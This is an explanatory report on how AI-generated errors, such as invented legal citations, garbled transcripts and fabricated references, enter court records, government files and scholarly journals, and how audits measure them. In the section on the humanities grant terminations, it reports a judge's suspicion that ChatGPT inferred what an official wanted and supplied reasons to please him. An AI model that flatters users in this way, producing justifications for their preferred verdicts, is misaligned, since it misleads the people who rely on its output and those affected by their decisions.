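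Wingate gave an explanation in October, after Grassley wrote to him too. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the legal reasoning. Grassley (2025) had contrasted Wingate's handling of the errors with another case in the same court, in which a magistrate judge made a lawyer explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief.

Wingate's letter is dated a day after Neals's, and parts of the two are nearly identical. Both judges describe an early draft that had skipped the standard review, and both add, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." One judge may have worked from the other's letter, or both from a shared text, so the letters can't be counted as two independent accounts of how such mistakes happen. The release of a wrong draft also explains Wingate's case less well, because his corrected order still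 contained an apparently invented case.

Both judges changed their procedures. Neals replaced his oral ban on generative AI in legal research and drafting with a written one and tightened his review of drafts. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently and requires staff to print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. The printing rule is crude but good because staff cannot print a case that does not exist, though it would not have caught the eleven extra plaintiffs. A written ban is clearer than an oral one, but the intern had already ignored two sets of rules, so the tighter review in Neals's chambers probably matters more than the written ban.

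The State appealed a longer-term injunction that Wingate granted in August 2025. At the hearing a year later, judges on the federal appeals court for the region asked whether another judge should take over the case. The plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that the matter was serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the original order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). In October 2026 the court vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors," as quoted in Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*.

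### Should a court delete its mistake?

Both judges said they removed the faulty rulings so that no one would rely on them. They worried particularly about people without lawyers, who might find an opinion online and cite it in good faith. Grassley asked the judges whether they would restore the originals and why they had not marked the replacements "CORRECTED." In a Senate speech, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he also pointed out that the parties in both cases had lawyers who could challenge the errors. He feared that if the same thing had happened to a poor or unrepresented litigant, the truth might never have come out.

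The judges' worry is reasonable, and the Outlook notice shows that the risk was real. But removing a ruling protects only people who have not yet seen it, and does not stop existing copies from spreading. Someone who had saved the June CorMedix opinion and checked the docket again would learn that the judge had withdrawn it, but not which statements were false. A false quotation may also spread without the rest of the opinion. A lawyer who copied one into a brief would probably attribute it to the older case that supposedly contained it, and a reader of that brief would have no reason to check the CorMedix docket.

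The removals also didn't hide much from anyone who knew where to look. Lichtman had attached the June opinion to his letter, and a party in Mississippi had attached Wingate's order to a motion, so both remain in the court files as exhibits. This weakens Grassley's charge of concealment. It also weakens the judges' case for removal, because the faulty text is still available in a place where a reader is less likely to see a warning.

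The obvious compromise is to leave the ruling in place, stamp "withdrawn" on every page and list its errors, much as journals do with retracted papers. That would have met both the judges' concern about unwary readers and the senator's concern about accountability. Neither judge explained why it would not work, though Wingate wrote that leaving a flawed opinion in place would be confusing and that no policy required him to mark the new one.

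### How Westlaw and Lexis handle invented cases

Most American lawyers read opinions through research services, the biggest of which are Westlaw and Lexis, rather than on a court's docket. These services load the text of new opinions, turn the citations in them into links, and keep a citator for each case, which lists the later decisions that cite it. A lawyer can then reach a new opinion from any other case that mentions it.

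An early test of how this process handles an invented case came on June 22, 2023, when Judge Kevin Castel attached one to his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline. Two New York lawyers had filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The opinion he attached, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried a watermark warning readers not to cite it.

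According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian who kept refreshing both services that night saw them load the full text of *Varghese* and add links to its citations, which led to other fake cases. Human readers could easily see the watermark, but it did not keep the text out. Within a few days, both companies had removed the text, added disclaimers and inserted the fake opinion as an image, without searchable text or links.

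By 2026 both services had a routine for opinions that discuss or cite an invented authority. They put a warning at the top and leave the citation in place without a link. But a false citation can have the volume and page number of a real case, as *Twigg* did, and the services have sometimes linked the invented name to the real decision. Lexis is now trying to prevent this by quarantining suspect citations. It also plans to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it, such as a fictional case or an invented quotation from a real one.

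The numbers of labeled opinions on June 5, 2026 are below, next to the number of American cases listed at the start of that month in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

| | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled by Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Labeled by Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |
| In Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |

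The three lists may not contain the same cases, so the figures do not give an exact rate of coverage. Still, the services come close to Charlotin's total for federal courts and fall well short of it for state courts, which issued the orders in *Payne* and the dog custody case.

The labels' wording is a bigger problem for accepted errors. Westlaw's warning describes the citations as "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and as "not attributable to the Court." This is right for *Mata*, where the judge exposed the fakes. It would be wrong for the order in *Payne*, because a judge who signs an order adopts its citations, and for the June CorMedix opinion, because no party or counsel was involved. Lexis avoids this mistake by not assigning blame. Its notice refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and states that they are relevant to the decision. But the same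 notice would appear on an opinion that punishes a lawyer for citing an invented case and on one that depends on the invented case, and only the second is unsafe to rely on.

A service could fix this by adding a sentence that states whether the court relied on the citation. Finding the opinions that need it would be harder, because a judge who has been fooled writes about an invented case exactly as he would about a real one. An editor or a keyword search can spot an opinion about a lawyer's fake citations because the judge describes the problem in it.

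### The fake case that almost nobody cited

Publication in a court document has not been enough to make the invented case *Varghese* pass for law, even though it has appeared for three years in *Mata*, one of the best-known rulings on AI. By June 2026, Lexis listed 289 decisions citing *Mata* and Westlaw listed 265. According to the UNC librarian, only one other court had cited *Varghese*. A federal appeals court did so in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), where it was disciplining a lawyer and used *Varghese* as an example of the danger of invented cases.

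This is good evidence against the more alarming versions of the ripple theory. Hundreds of judges and clerks wrote about a ruling with a fake opinion attached, and the librarian found no decision in which any of them mistook the fake for law. Exposure prevents that mistake, at least when it comes with a watermark, a disclaimer, broken links and worldwide publicity.

The count is weak evidence about accepted errors, because *Varghese* was never accepted: Castel published it as a fake. A reader of *Mata* would understand that no court had relied on the case, whereas a reader of the original orders in *Shahid* or *Payne* would almost certainly think the court had relied on the cases it cited. The count also covers only court decisions and leaves out briefs, in which lawyers may have cited *Varghese* without any judge remarking on it.

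A fairer test would start with an invented case that a judge cited in good faith and nobody challenged, then count the later decisions that cite it. Such a case is hard to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes software from Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free archive of court opinions. The software compares citations with more than 18 million in the archive and flags those it cannot match. Lawyers can use it to check briefs, but a researcher could run it on judges' opinions and see whether any of the unmatched cases appear in more than one. Most of the hits would probably be misprints or genuine cases missing from the archive. The software would also miss false quotations attributed to real cases, like those in CorMedix.

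### What 2,334 cases leave out

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the scale of the problem, and a federal appeals court has cited it by name. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where a court discussed AI use without confirming it. The database does not try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

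If a judge signs an order without noticing that it cites an invented case, Charlotin has no finding to record unless an appeal court makes one later. Estimating the number of accepted errors from the total would require knowing what share of fabrications courts catch, and nobody has measured that.

Charlotin is not alarmed. He told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when the article appeared, with more than a month to go. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, though the counts for recent quarters may rise as he hears of more decisions.

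The decline could also partly reflect a change in the kind of mistake. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief that cited the withdrawn CorMedix opinion would make this kind of error. A judge who checked only that the case exists would miss it, because CorMedix is a real case, and its judge reached the same result in another opinion seven weeks later.

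## What happens when AI errors enter government reports, transcripts and files?

AI errors get into government reports and into records such as transcripts, police reports and clinical notes, but outsiders have a much better chance of finding the ones in government reports. Readers can look for the documents cited in a government report's footnotes, just as anyone with a legal database can check a court opinion against the cases it cites. The other records mostly have no footnotes. They are often the only account of what somebody said, and later decisions are based on them.

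### Reports with invented sources

The White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on children's health in May 2025. Reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. Experts then told The Washington Post that the citations had patterns typical of AI output. According to Haber, the initial response dismissed the problem as "formatting issues", and a revised version of the report followed. "Formatting issues" was a poor description, because a reader can still find a study when its citation has a formatting error, such as a wrong page number.

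The executive order that created the commission called for a strategy based on this report's findings, and the commission published one that September. This does not show that any policy in the strategy depended on an invented study.

The consulting firm Deloitte also gave governments in two countries reports with false citations. Australia's employment department paid it about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the department released a corrected version with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, and the firm refunded part of its fee. The next month The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations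 in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the province. Deloitte stood by its conclusions in both cases.

A World Bank paper on obesity trends also contained at least 14 fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Governments use the World Bank's research in planning, but nobody seems to have traced an invented source from any of these documents into a later report.

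Deloitte's defense holds only for conclusions that had support besides the nonexistent sources. A workforce plan might well rest on staffing figures and interviews, with the citations added for appearance. But a reader who trusted the footnotes can't tell which conclusions had real support, and replacing the footnotes doesn't help, because it corrects only the part of the report that outsiders can check.

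### The transcript in *Williams v. State*

On July 23, 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals decided the case of a man named Williams, who had received a 40-year sentence after selling drugs to someone who died of an overdose. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) reproduces footnotes in which the judges complained about the official trial transcript. Numerous typos changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections. Some witnesses and lawyers had the wrong names. The transcript attributed an objection to the bailiff, and a prosecution motion and closing argument to the trial court.

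The judges inferred from these mistakes that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript, and reminded people who use such tools to proofread. They thought they could still review the case despite the errors.

The inference about AI is reasonable, but nobody established what software the court reporter had used. *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argues that the errors almost certainly came from a speech-to-text program whose draft the reporter failed to correct. Such a program guesses the words from the sound and then, in a separate step called diarization, guesses who spoke them. A mistake in diarization would explain the objection attributed to the bailiff. According to the post, this is not really generative AI. A commenter replied that several popular speech recognizers now use the same basic design as chatbots,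 and that the reporter might also have asked an AI assistant to revise the text. The dispute matters for fixing the software but less for Williams, since either way a person submitted a machine's draft as the official record without reading it closely.

The judges caught the glaring errors because bailiffs do not object and judges do not argue the prosecution's case. Even then, they had to guess who had spoken, writing that the motion was "presumably" the State's and the objection "presumably" Williams's. Errors the judges could not see are more worrying. If the software had turned a witness's "I did" into "I didn't", the transcript would still have made sense.

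### Why appeal judges rarely look behind a transcript

Appeal judges generally decide whether the trial judge made a mistake by reading the record of the trial. They do not hear the witnesses again, so if the transcript is wrong, they will usually be wrong about what happened at the trial without knowing it.

The trial lawyers are best placed to prevent this, because they were in the room and should correct the transcript before the appeal. Many don't bother, according to Simple Justice, and many can't remember exactly who said what. The appeal often goes to a new lawyer, who has no memory of the trial and may have to rely on the trial lawyer her client has just fired.

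Courts can order a new trial when part of the record is missing. In *Cleveland v. McGervey*, described in ABA Journal, an Ohio trial court did not turn on its audio system until after the prosecution had begun its cross-examination. The appeal court could not review the trial properly, so it ordered a new one. A North Carolina court had done the same a few years earlier, after crucial parts of the victim's testimony were lost in a malfunction.

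A defendant may be better off when a recorder breaks down than when transcription software gets words wrong and nobody notices. A gap in the transcript is obvious, but a transcript with wrong words looks complete, so the appeal goes ahead.

In a child custody case, a Virginia judge refused an outsider's request for the trial's automatic transcript, which no court reporter had certified. According to Spill's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*, one reason was that readers, particularly those not involved in the case, might misunderstand what had happened. Appeal judges could misunderstand it too, since they were not at the trial either.

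States are taking different approaches to AI transcripts. On December 4, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law does not require certified court reporters to prepare the transcripts of depositions, which are sworn interviews taken before trial. ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) predicts that lawyers will use more AI as a result. The Minnesota Legislative Coordinating Commission's *MN Human Oversight bill draft* defines human oversight of AI-made court records as active review, verification and certification by qualified court personnel, so signing an unread draft would not be enough.

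### The doubtful case of *Scott v. Collier*

*AI Errors Infiltrate Federal Court Transcripts*, by the pseudonymous writer txid, describes a more dramatic opinion, *Scott v. Collier*, which a federal appeals court supposedly issued on July 24, 2026, the day after *Williams*. In this account, the transcription software misheard people and also made up a witness's answer.

The article's account of the case isn't reliable enough to use without checking the opinion itself. It gives no docket number, and in one of its examples the transcript supposedly reversed the meaning of a remark by recording "incredible" where the speaker had said "not credible", but the two mean the same thing. The date and the mild reminder to the court reporter resemble those in the Indiana decision, so a person or a program may have garbled that case and made up the other details.

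Accounts of the real decision also disagree about who wrote its footnote on the transcript. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* and Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged*, a transcription company's blog post, both name Judge Paul Felix, while Language Log names Judge Jeffrey Marchal. Readers can resolve this small disagreement by checking the signed decision, but establishing who made the objection at Williams's trial would require a recording, if anyone kept one.

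### Police reports and clinical notes

Software can now draft a police report from an officer's body camera audio, or a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. The officer or doctor should correct the draft before signing it. A prosecutor then reads the signed report when deciding whether to bring charges, and the next doctor reads the signed note before seeing the patient.

Suppose a patient says she has stopped taking a blood thinner, but the AI-drafted note lists it among her current medicines and her doctor signs it. A second doctor copies the list into a new note. A third doctor sees two notes that agree and may mistake the copy for independent confirmation. This gives us reason to expect such errors to last, but it doesn't show how common they are.

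Errors in police reports are harder to catch than errors in medical records, because a later doctor can ask the patient again. An officer who testifies a year later will probably reread the report first, so the testimony is not independent of the AI draft. The defense can compare the report with the video if the department has kept the footage, but needs some reason to watch hours of it.

Invented citations are easier to correct than errors in a record of what a patient said, because libraries and databases list the studies that exist. Any reader can search for a cited study and show others that the search found nothing, but there is no similar list of what patients said. US evidence law trusts public records partly because officials probably won't remember the details without them. If the details have been forgotten, though, nobody can say with confidence that a record is wrong.

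### Grants that ended after a question to ChatGPT

It can take a lawsuit to find out how an official file came about. In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant recipients sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the judge, McMahon (2026), used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how the grants had been ended.

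President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's staff rated each grant on its connection to DEI and similar subjects. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had experience managing grants. Fox took the grants that the staff had marked "N/A", meaning these subjects did not apply, and pasted the short description of each into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

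The prompt had at least two flaws. It asked whether a project related "at all" to diversity, a topic so broad that almost any humanities project does. It also required the model to begin with yes or no. A model answering in that order generally gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation is more likely to justify the verdict than to test it.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. Its explanation mentioned only plastics, officials, waste and infrastructure, and ended with "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone could explain most of the results.

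Fox put the answers into the final spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their funding wherever the rationale made clear that they had no DEI component. He was arguing from a chatbot's output as if it were the government's reasoning, which is good evidence that AI text in an official file can pass for human judgment. Still, he thought some of the rationales were inadequate, and later testified that one of them "mischaracterizes the grant".

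Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's recommendation. DOGE staff sent the termination letters from outside the agency's email system and typed McDonald's signature on them, with his permission to use his name. Recipients would have inferred from the signature that the head of the agency had made the decision, but McDonald told Fox in an email, "it's your decision".

It is unclear how many cancellations depended on ChatGPT's answers. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal" and listed some projects as "Craziest Grants". Since so few grants survived, ChatGPT's rationales may often have justified cancellations that DOGE would have made anyway.

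The letters mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients could not have corrected the rationale. The standard letter also contained an error that did not require a chatbot. It stated that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had made such a finding about the individual recipients.

Judges who review an agency's decision rely on its file much as appeal judges rely on a transcript. The file should contain everything the decision makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents, which contained nothing about ChatGPT, the selection criteria or DOGE's part in the process. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more, including the prompt and its outputs. She found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete. The new documents let the plaintiffs' lawyers compare each answer with the description Fox had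 pasted in and question him about it under oath. If a witness was misheard, nobody can check the transcript this way without a recording.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it." She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that the officials had meaningfully reviewed the rationales, as quoted in the law firm Sidley's summary, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*. She ruled in May 2026 that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. None of these grounds depends on the use of AI, so the result would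 probably have been the same if an intern had written the rationales.

The ruling came a year after the first lawsuit. The plaintiffs included three national scholarly associations and a guild with more than 14,000 members. A patient whose notes list the wrong medicine, or a defendant whose transcript contains a wrong word, will rarely have the support of such organizations.

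## How do invented references enter journals and gather citations?

Software can look up every title in a journal's reference lists, and several teams have used it to count invented references. One team estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone, while another found 4,046 in just over three years. Most of the difference comes from how they counted.

These audits measure how often invented references get into print. There is much less evidence about whether other authors then copy those references or search engines list them as though the works existed.

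### An estimate of 146,932

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from four collections. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use arXiv to post preprints, which are papers that no journal has yet reviewed, and biologists use bioRxiv to do the same. SSRN serves mainly social scientists and lawyers. PubMed Central is a US government library of biomedical journal articles, from which the team took a 10% sample.

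The team first searched for each title in two large open catalogs, which contained 95.1% of them. Many of the others were news stories and reports that the catalogs aren't meant to cover, or titles that software had garbled while reading the reference. After the team removed the news stories and reports and repaired the garbled titles, 1.54% of references had no match. The team then found some of these in Google Scholar.

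A title can fail all these searches and still be real, for instance if it appeared in an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured what share of references went unmatched before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when few authors could have been using a chatbot. They treated that fairly steady share as their method's error rate and attributed only the later excess to AI. If 0.2% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.5% had none afterward, they would estimate that 0.3% were invented, but they could not tell which ones.

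By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. That comes to about 12,700 invented references in one month, 8,140 of them in PubMed Central. The data stop there, so the team used an exponential curve to project the last four months and reached a total of 146,932 for the year. The projection doesn't justify that much precision, and "roughly 150,000" would be fairer.

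The evidence that AI caused the rise is good but indirect. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. Invented references were more common in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. To check whether authors had instead begun to cite newer or more obscure work that the catalogs lacked, Zhao and colleagues had students search by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share that turned out not to exist was broadly in line with the estimates.

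The invented references were also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. A reader who comes across one false reference among forty real ones has little reason to be suspicious, especially since the false ones tend to carry familiar names. When Zhao and colleagues could link the supposed author of an invented arXiv reference to a real person, that person had on average 69% more publications than authors cited in comparable real references.

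### What gets past moderators and editors

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv moderators had rejected. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts most submissions, and the team estimated that 78.8% of invented references still got through. arXiv moderation does not include a reference check, and moderators may look at no more than a title and abstract. They probably stopped many of the invented references by rejecting manuscripts that were bad in other ways.

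The team found the later journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. It estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there, even though journal editors and reviewers are supposed to read more closely.

However, this sample contains only preprints that a journal accepted. It excludes manuscripts that an editor rejected because of their references and no other journal took. The 85.3% therefore measures how often an invented reference stays in a paper that a journal publishes, not how often journals accept papers with invented references.

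Some evidence suggests that publishers keep many invented references out. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, interviewed a journal editor who had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. They also quote the head of Grounded AI, which sells reference screening, as saying that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. The company has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is compatible with the 85.3%.

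Multiplying the two rates would not show what share of invented references survive from submission to print, because the rates come from different collections of papers. The first is the share of invented references in arXiv submissions, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, that moderators let through. The second covers biology papers that bioRxiv had posted and a journal had already accepted. Nobody has followed one set of manuscripts through both stages.

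### Why another audit found only 4,046

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the smaller count in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that they examined 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026, and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

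Zhao and colleagues covered three more collections than the *Lancet* audit, but this explains little of the difference. They estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found there in more than three years. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the audit's rate for the end of 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. For an average month's papers, that is about 340 invented references, so Zhao and colleagues' method gives a figure more than twenty times as high for the same library at nearly the same time.

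The *Lancet* audit began with identifiers, the permanent numbers that publishers and PubMed assign to articles. Its software looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. If they did not match, it searched for the title in four databases and counted the reference as invented only if none of them had it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two studies and notes that this method tested only the references with identifiers, about 97.1 million of 125.6 million. The other 28.5 million probably include a higher proportion of invented references, since an author or publisher who looks for the identifier of a nonexistent paper will not find one.

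Topaz and his colleagues also filtered their results heavily to avoid flagging real references. They estimated that 91% of the references their system flagged were invented. But Practical Neurology notes that they did not estimate how many it missed, so their total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues tried to estimate all invented references, including those no one could confirm individually. Their figure will be too high if anything besides AI made references harder to match after 2022.

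The *Nature* feature gives a rough way to judge between them. Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, and Naddaf and Quill's team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist. That is about one in 60 of the publications screened, not counting any cases among the 3,900 that nobody checked by hand. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters, so the rate is not directly comparable with the *Lancet* audit's one in 458 for that year. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the audit missed most invented references.

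Naddaf and Quill's extrapolation to more than 110,000 affected publications in 2025 does not confirm the figure of 146,932, though the numbers look similar. Naddaf and Quill were counting publications of every kind worldwide, while Zhao and colleagues were counting references in four collections.

Although their totals differ, both large audits found the sharp rise in mid-2024 and only a few invented references in a typical affected paper. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two. Some had far more, including a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were invented, each tailored to its narrow topic and credited to real urologists. AI may not be the only cause. Eleven papers in one surgical journal, with the same two authors at their center, shared 15 invented references. The audit associates this pattern with paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

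### Audits of conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which are small enough for people to check suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with a reference it could not match, and the researchers then searched for the cited works. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half of the 2025 papers came from the last conference of that year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software considered only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences.

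Only a tenth of the flagged papers contained an invented reference, so an audit that relied on the software alone would have overstated the problem tenfold. Kemal İlter made this kind of error in January 2026, when he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figures, he repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

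His first program had dropped the spaces between words, joined identifiers to the text that followed them, and failed to read any references from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 references that were actually invented. Zhao and colleagues also extracted many of their references from PDFs, but their 2021 baseline partly protects their results from such errors, since the same software would have made the same mistakes on papers from that year.

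Even careful audits of a single conference disagree about how many papers contain invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes a scan of papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The scan, by the AI-detection company GPTZero, found 100 invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers, or about one paper in 90. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in twenty papers from the same conference had at least two invented references.

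The definitions probably explain much of this. Russinovich and colleagues also count a reference as hallucinated if the work exists but the list of authors is substantially wrong. AI models often make that mistake, and an audit that checks only titles would miss it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. More than half of the responses were invented. When a model did name a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time. In the other cases, it typically got the first author right and made up the rest.

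In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. A team of 16 spent about a month checking the 2,530 citations that software had flagged. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined computing education research and counted only references with provably false details.

| Audit | Papers | What it counted | Share of papers affected |
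|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | Works that could not be found, or with at least two key details wrong | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences, 2025 | Untraceable works and badly wrong titles | 1.6% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS, 2025 | Probable inventions, checked by people | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two nonexistent works or badly wrong author lists | About 5% |
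| Denny and colleagues | One computing-education conference, 2026 | References with provably false details | 2.3% |

The shares aren't comparable across audits, but every audit that covers several years shows an increase. Denny and colleagues found 3 invented references at their main conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. They also found that database errors make some references look suspicious. Of 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match, 229 were correct in the published PDF and wrong only in the publisher's digital library.

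### How authors copy references they haven't checked

An invented reference does limited harm if it appears in only one paper. It does more harm if it starts a citation cascade, in which authors copy it from one document to the next without checking the source. Authors have long done this with real references, such as the 1980 letter about narcotics.

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints in citations of a famous 1973 physics paper to estimate how often authors copy citations instead of working from the original. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. It is very unlikely that 78 authors independently typed the same wrong page number. If the first author to make each misprint worked from the original and everyone who repeated it was copying,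 then 45 of the 196, or 23%, worked from the original.

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) gives the study's usual summary, that only about 20% of citers read the paper. This is slightly overstated, because the misprints only show who copied the reference, and a physicist might read a paper carefully and then copy the reference from somebody else's list. That caveat doesn't apply to an invented reference, because nobody can have read the work.

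In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg showed that such habits can make a scientific claim seem better supported than it is. He mapped every citation he could find that bore on the belief that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. The network had 242 papers and 675 citations. Authors tended to cite studies that supported the belief and ignore those that undermined it. Papers with no data of their own repeated the claim, multiplying its apparent support, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful applications for government research grants.

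This is the Woozle effect on a larger scale, and checking for invented references would not have prevented it, because the papers in Greenberg's network existed. An invented reference contains no contrary data, but a careful reader who looks for the paper can discover that it doesn't exist.

The best recent evidence of copying also concerns a real paper. Xu and colleagues found that 16 papers at three AI conferences cited *AugMix*, a 2020 paper on image recognition, under the same wrong title. Google Scholar listed 220 citations of that version. The researchers traced the error to OpenReview, a website where conferences publish papers and reviews, whose "cite" button supplied the wrong title. The citing authors may therefore have copied the title from OpenReview rather than from each other's papers.

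Most authors seem to get their references from Google Scholar. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, about 73% of those who described their habits used its cite button, and only 5% copied references from other papers. An error in an index can therefore reach many more authors than an error in one paper's reference list.

### How an index makes an invented work look real

Google Scholar tries to match each reference in the papers it covers to a document. When it fails, according to Tay, a librarian, it may create a citation-only entry marked "[CITATION]", which has a title, supposed authors and a count of the papers that cite the work, but nothing to open. This is useful for an old book that nobody has scanned, but an invented reference gets the same kind of entry. An author who searches for the title to check that the work exists will find a listing that seems to confirm it, and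 if the author then cites the work, the count goes up.

Tay's main example is an article with 43 citations in Google Scholar, credited to two real education researchers who had written about similar subjects but had not written that article. Many people assumed that a chatbot had made it up. Tay found that some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and suggests that somebody may have combined two real works or misremembered one.

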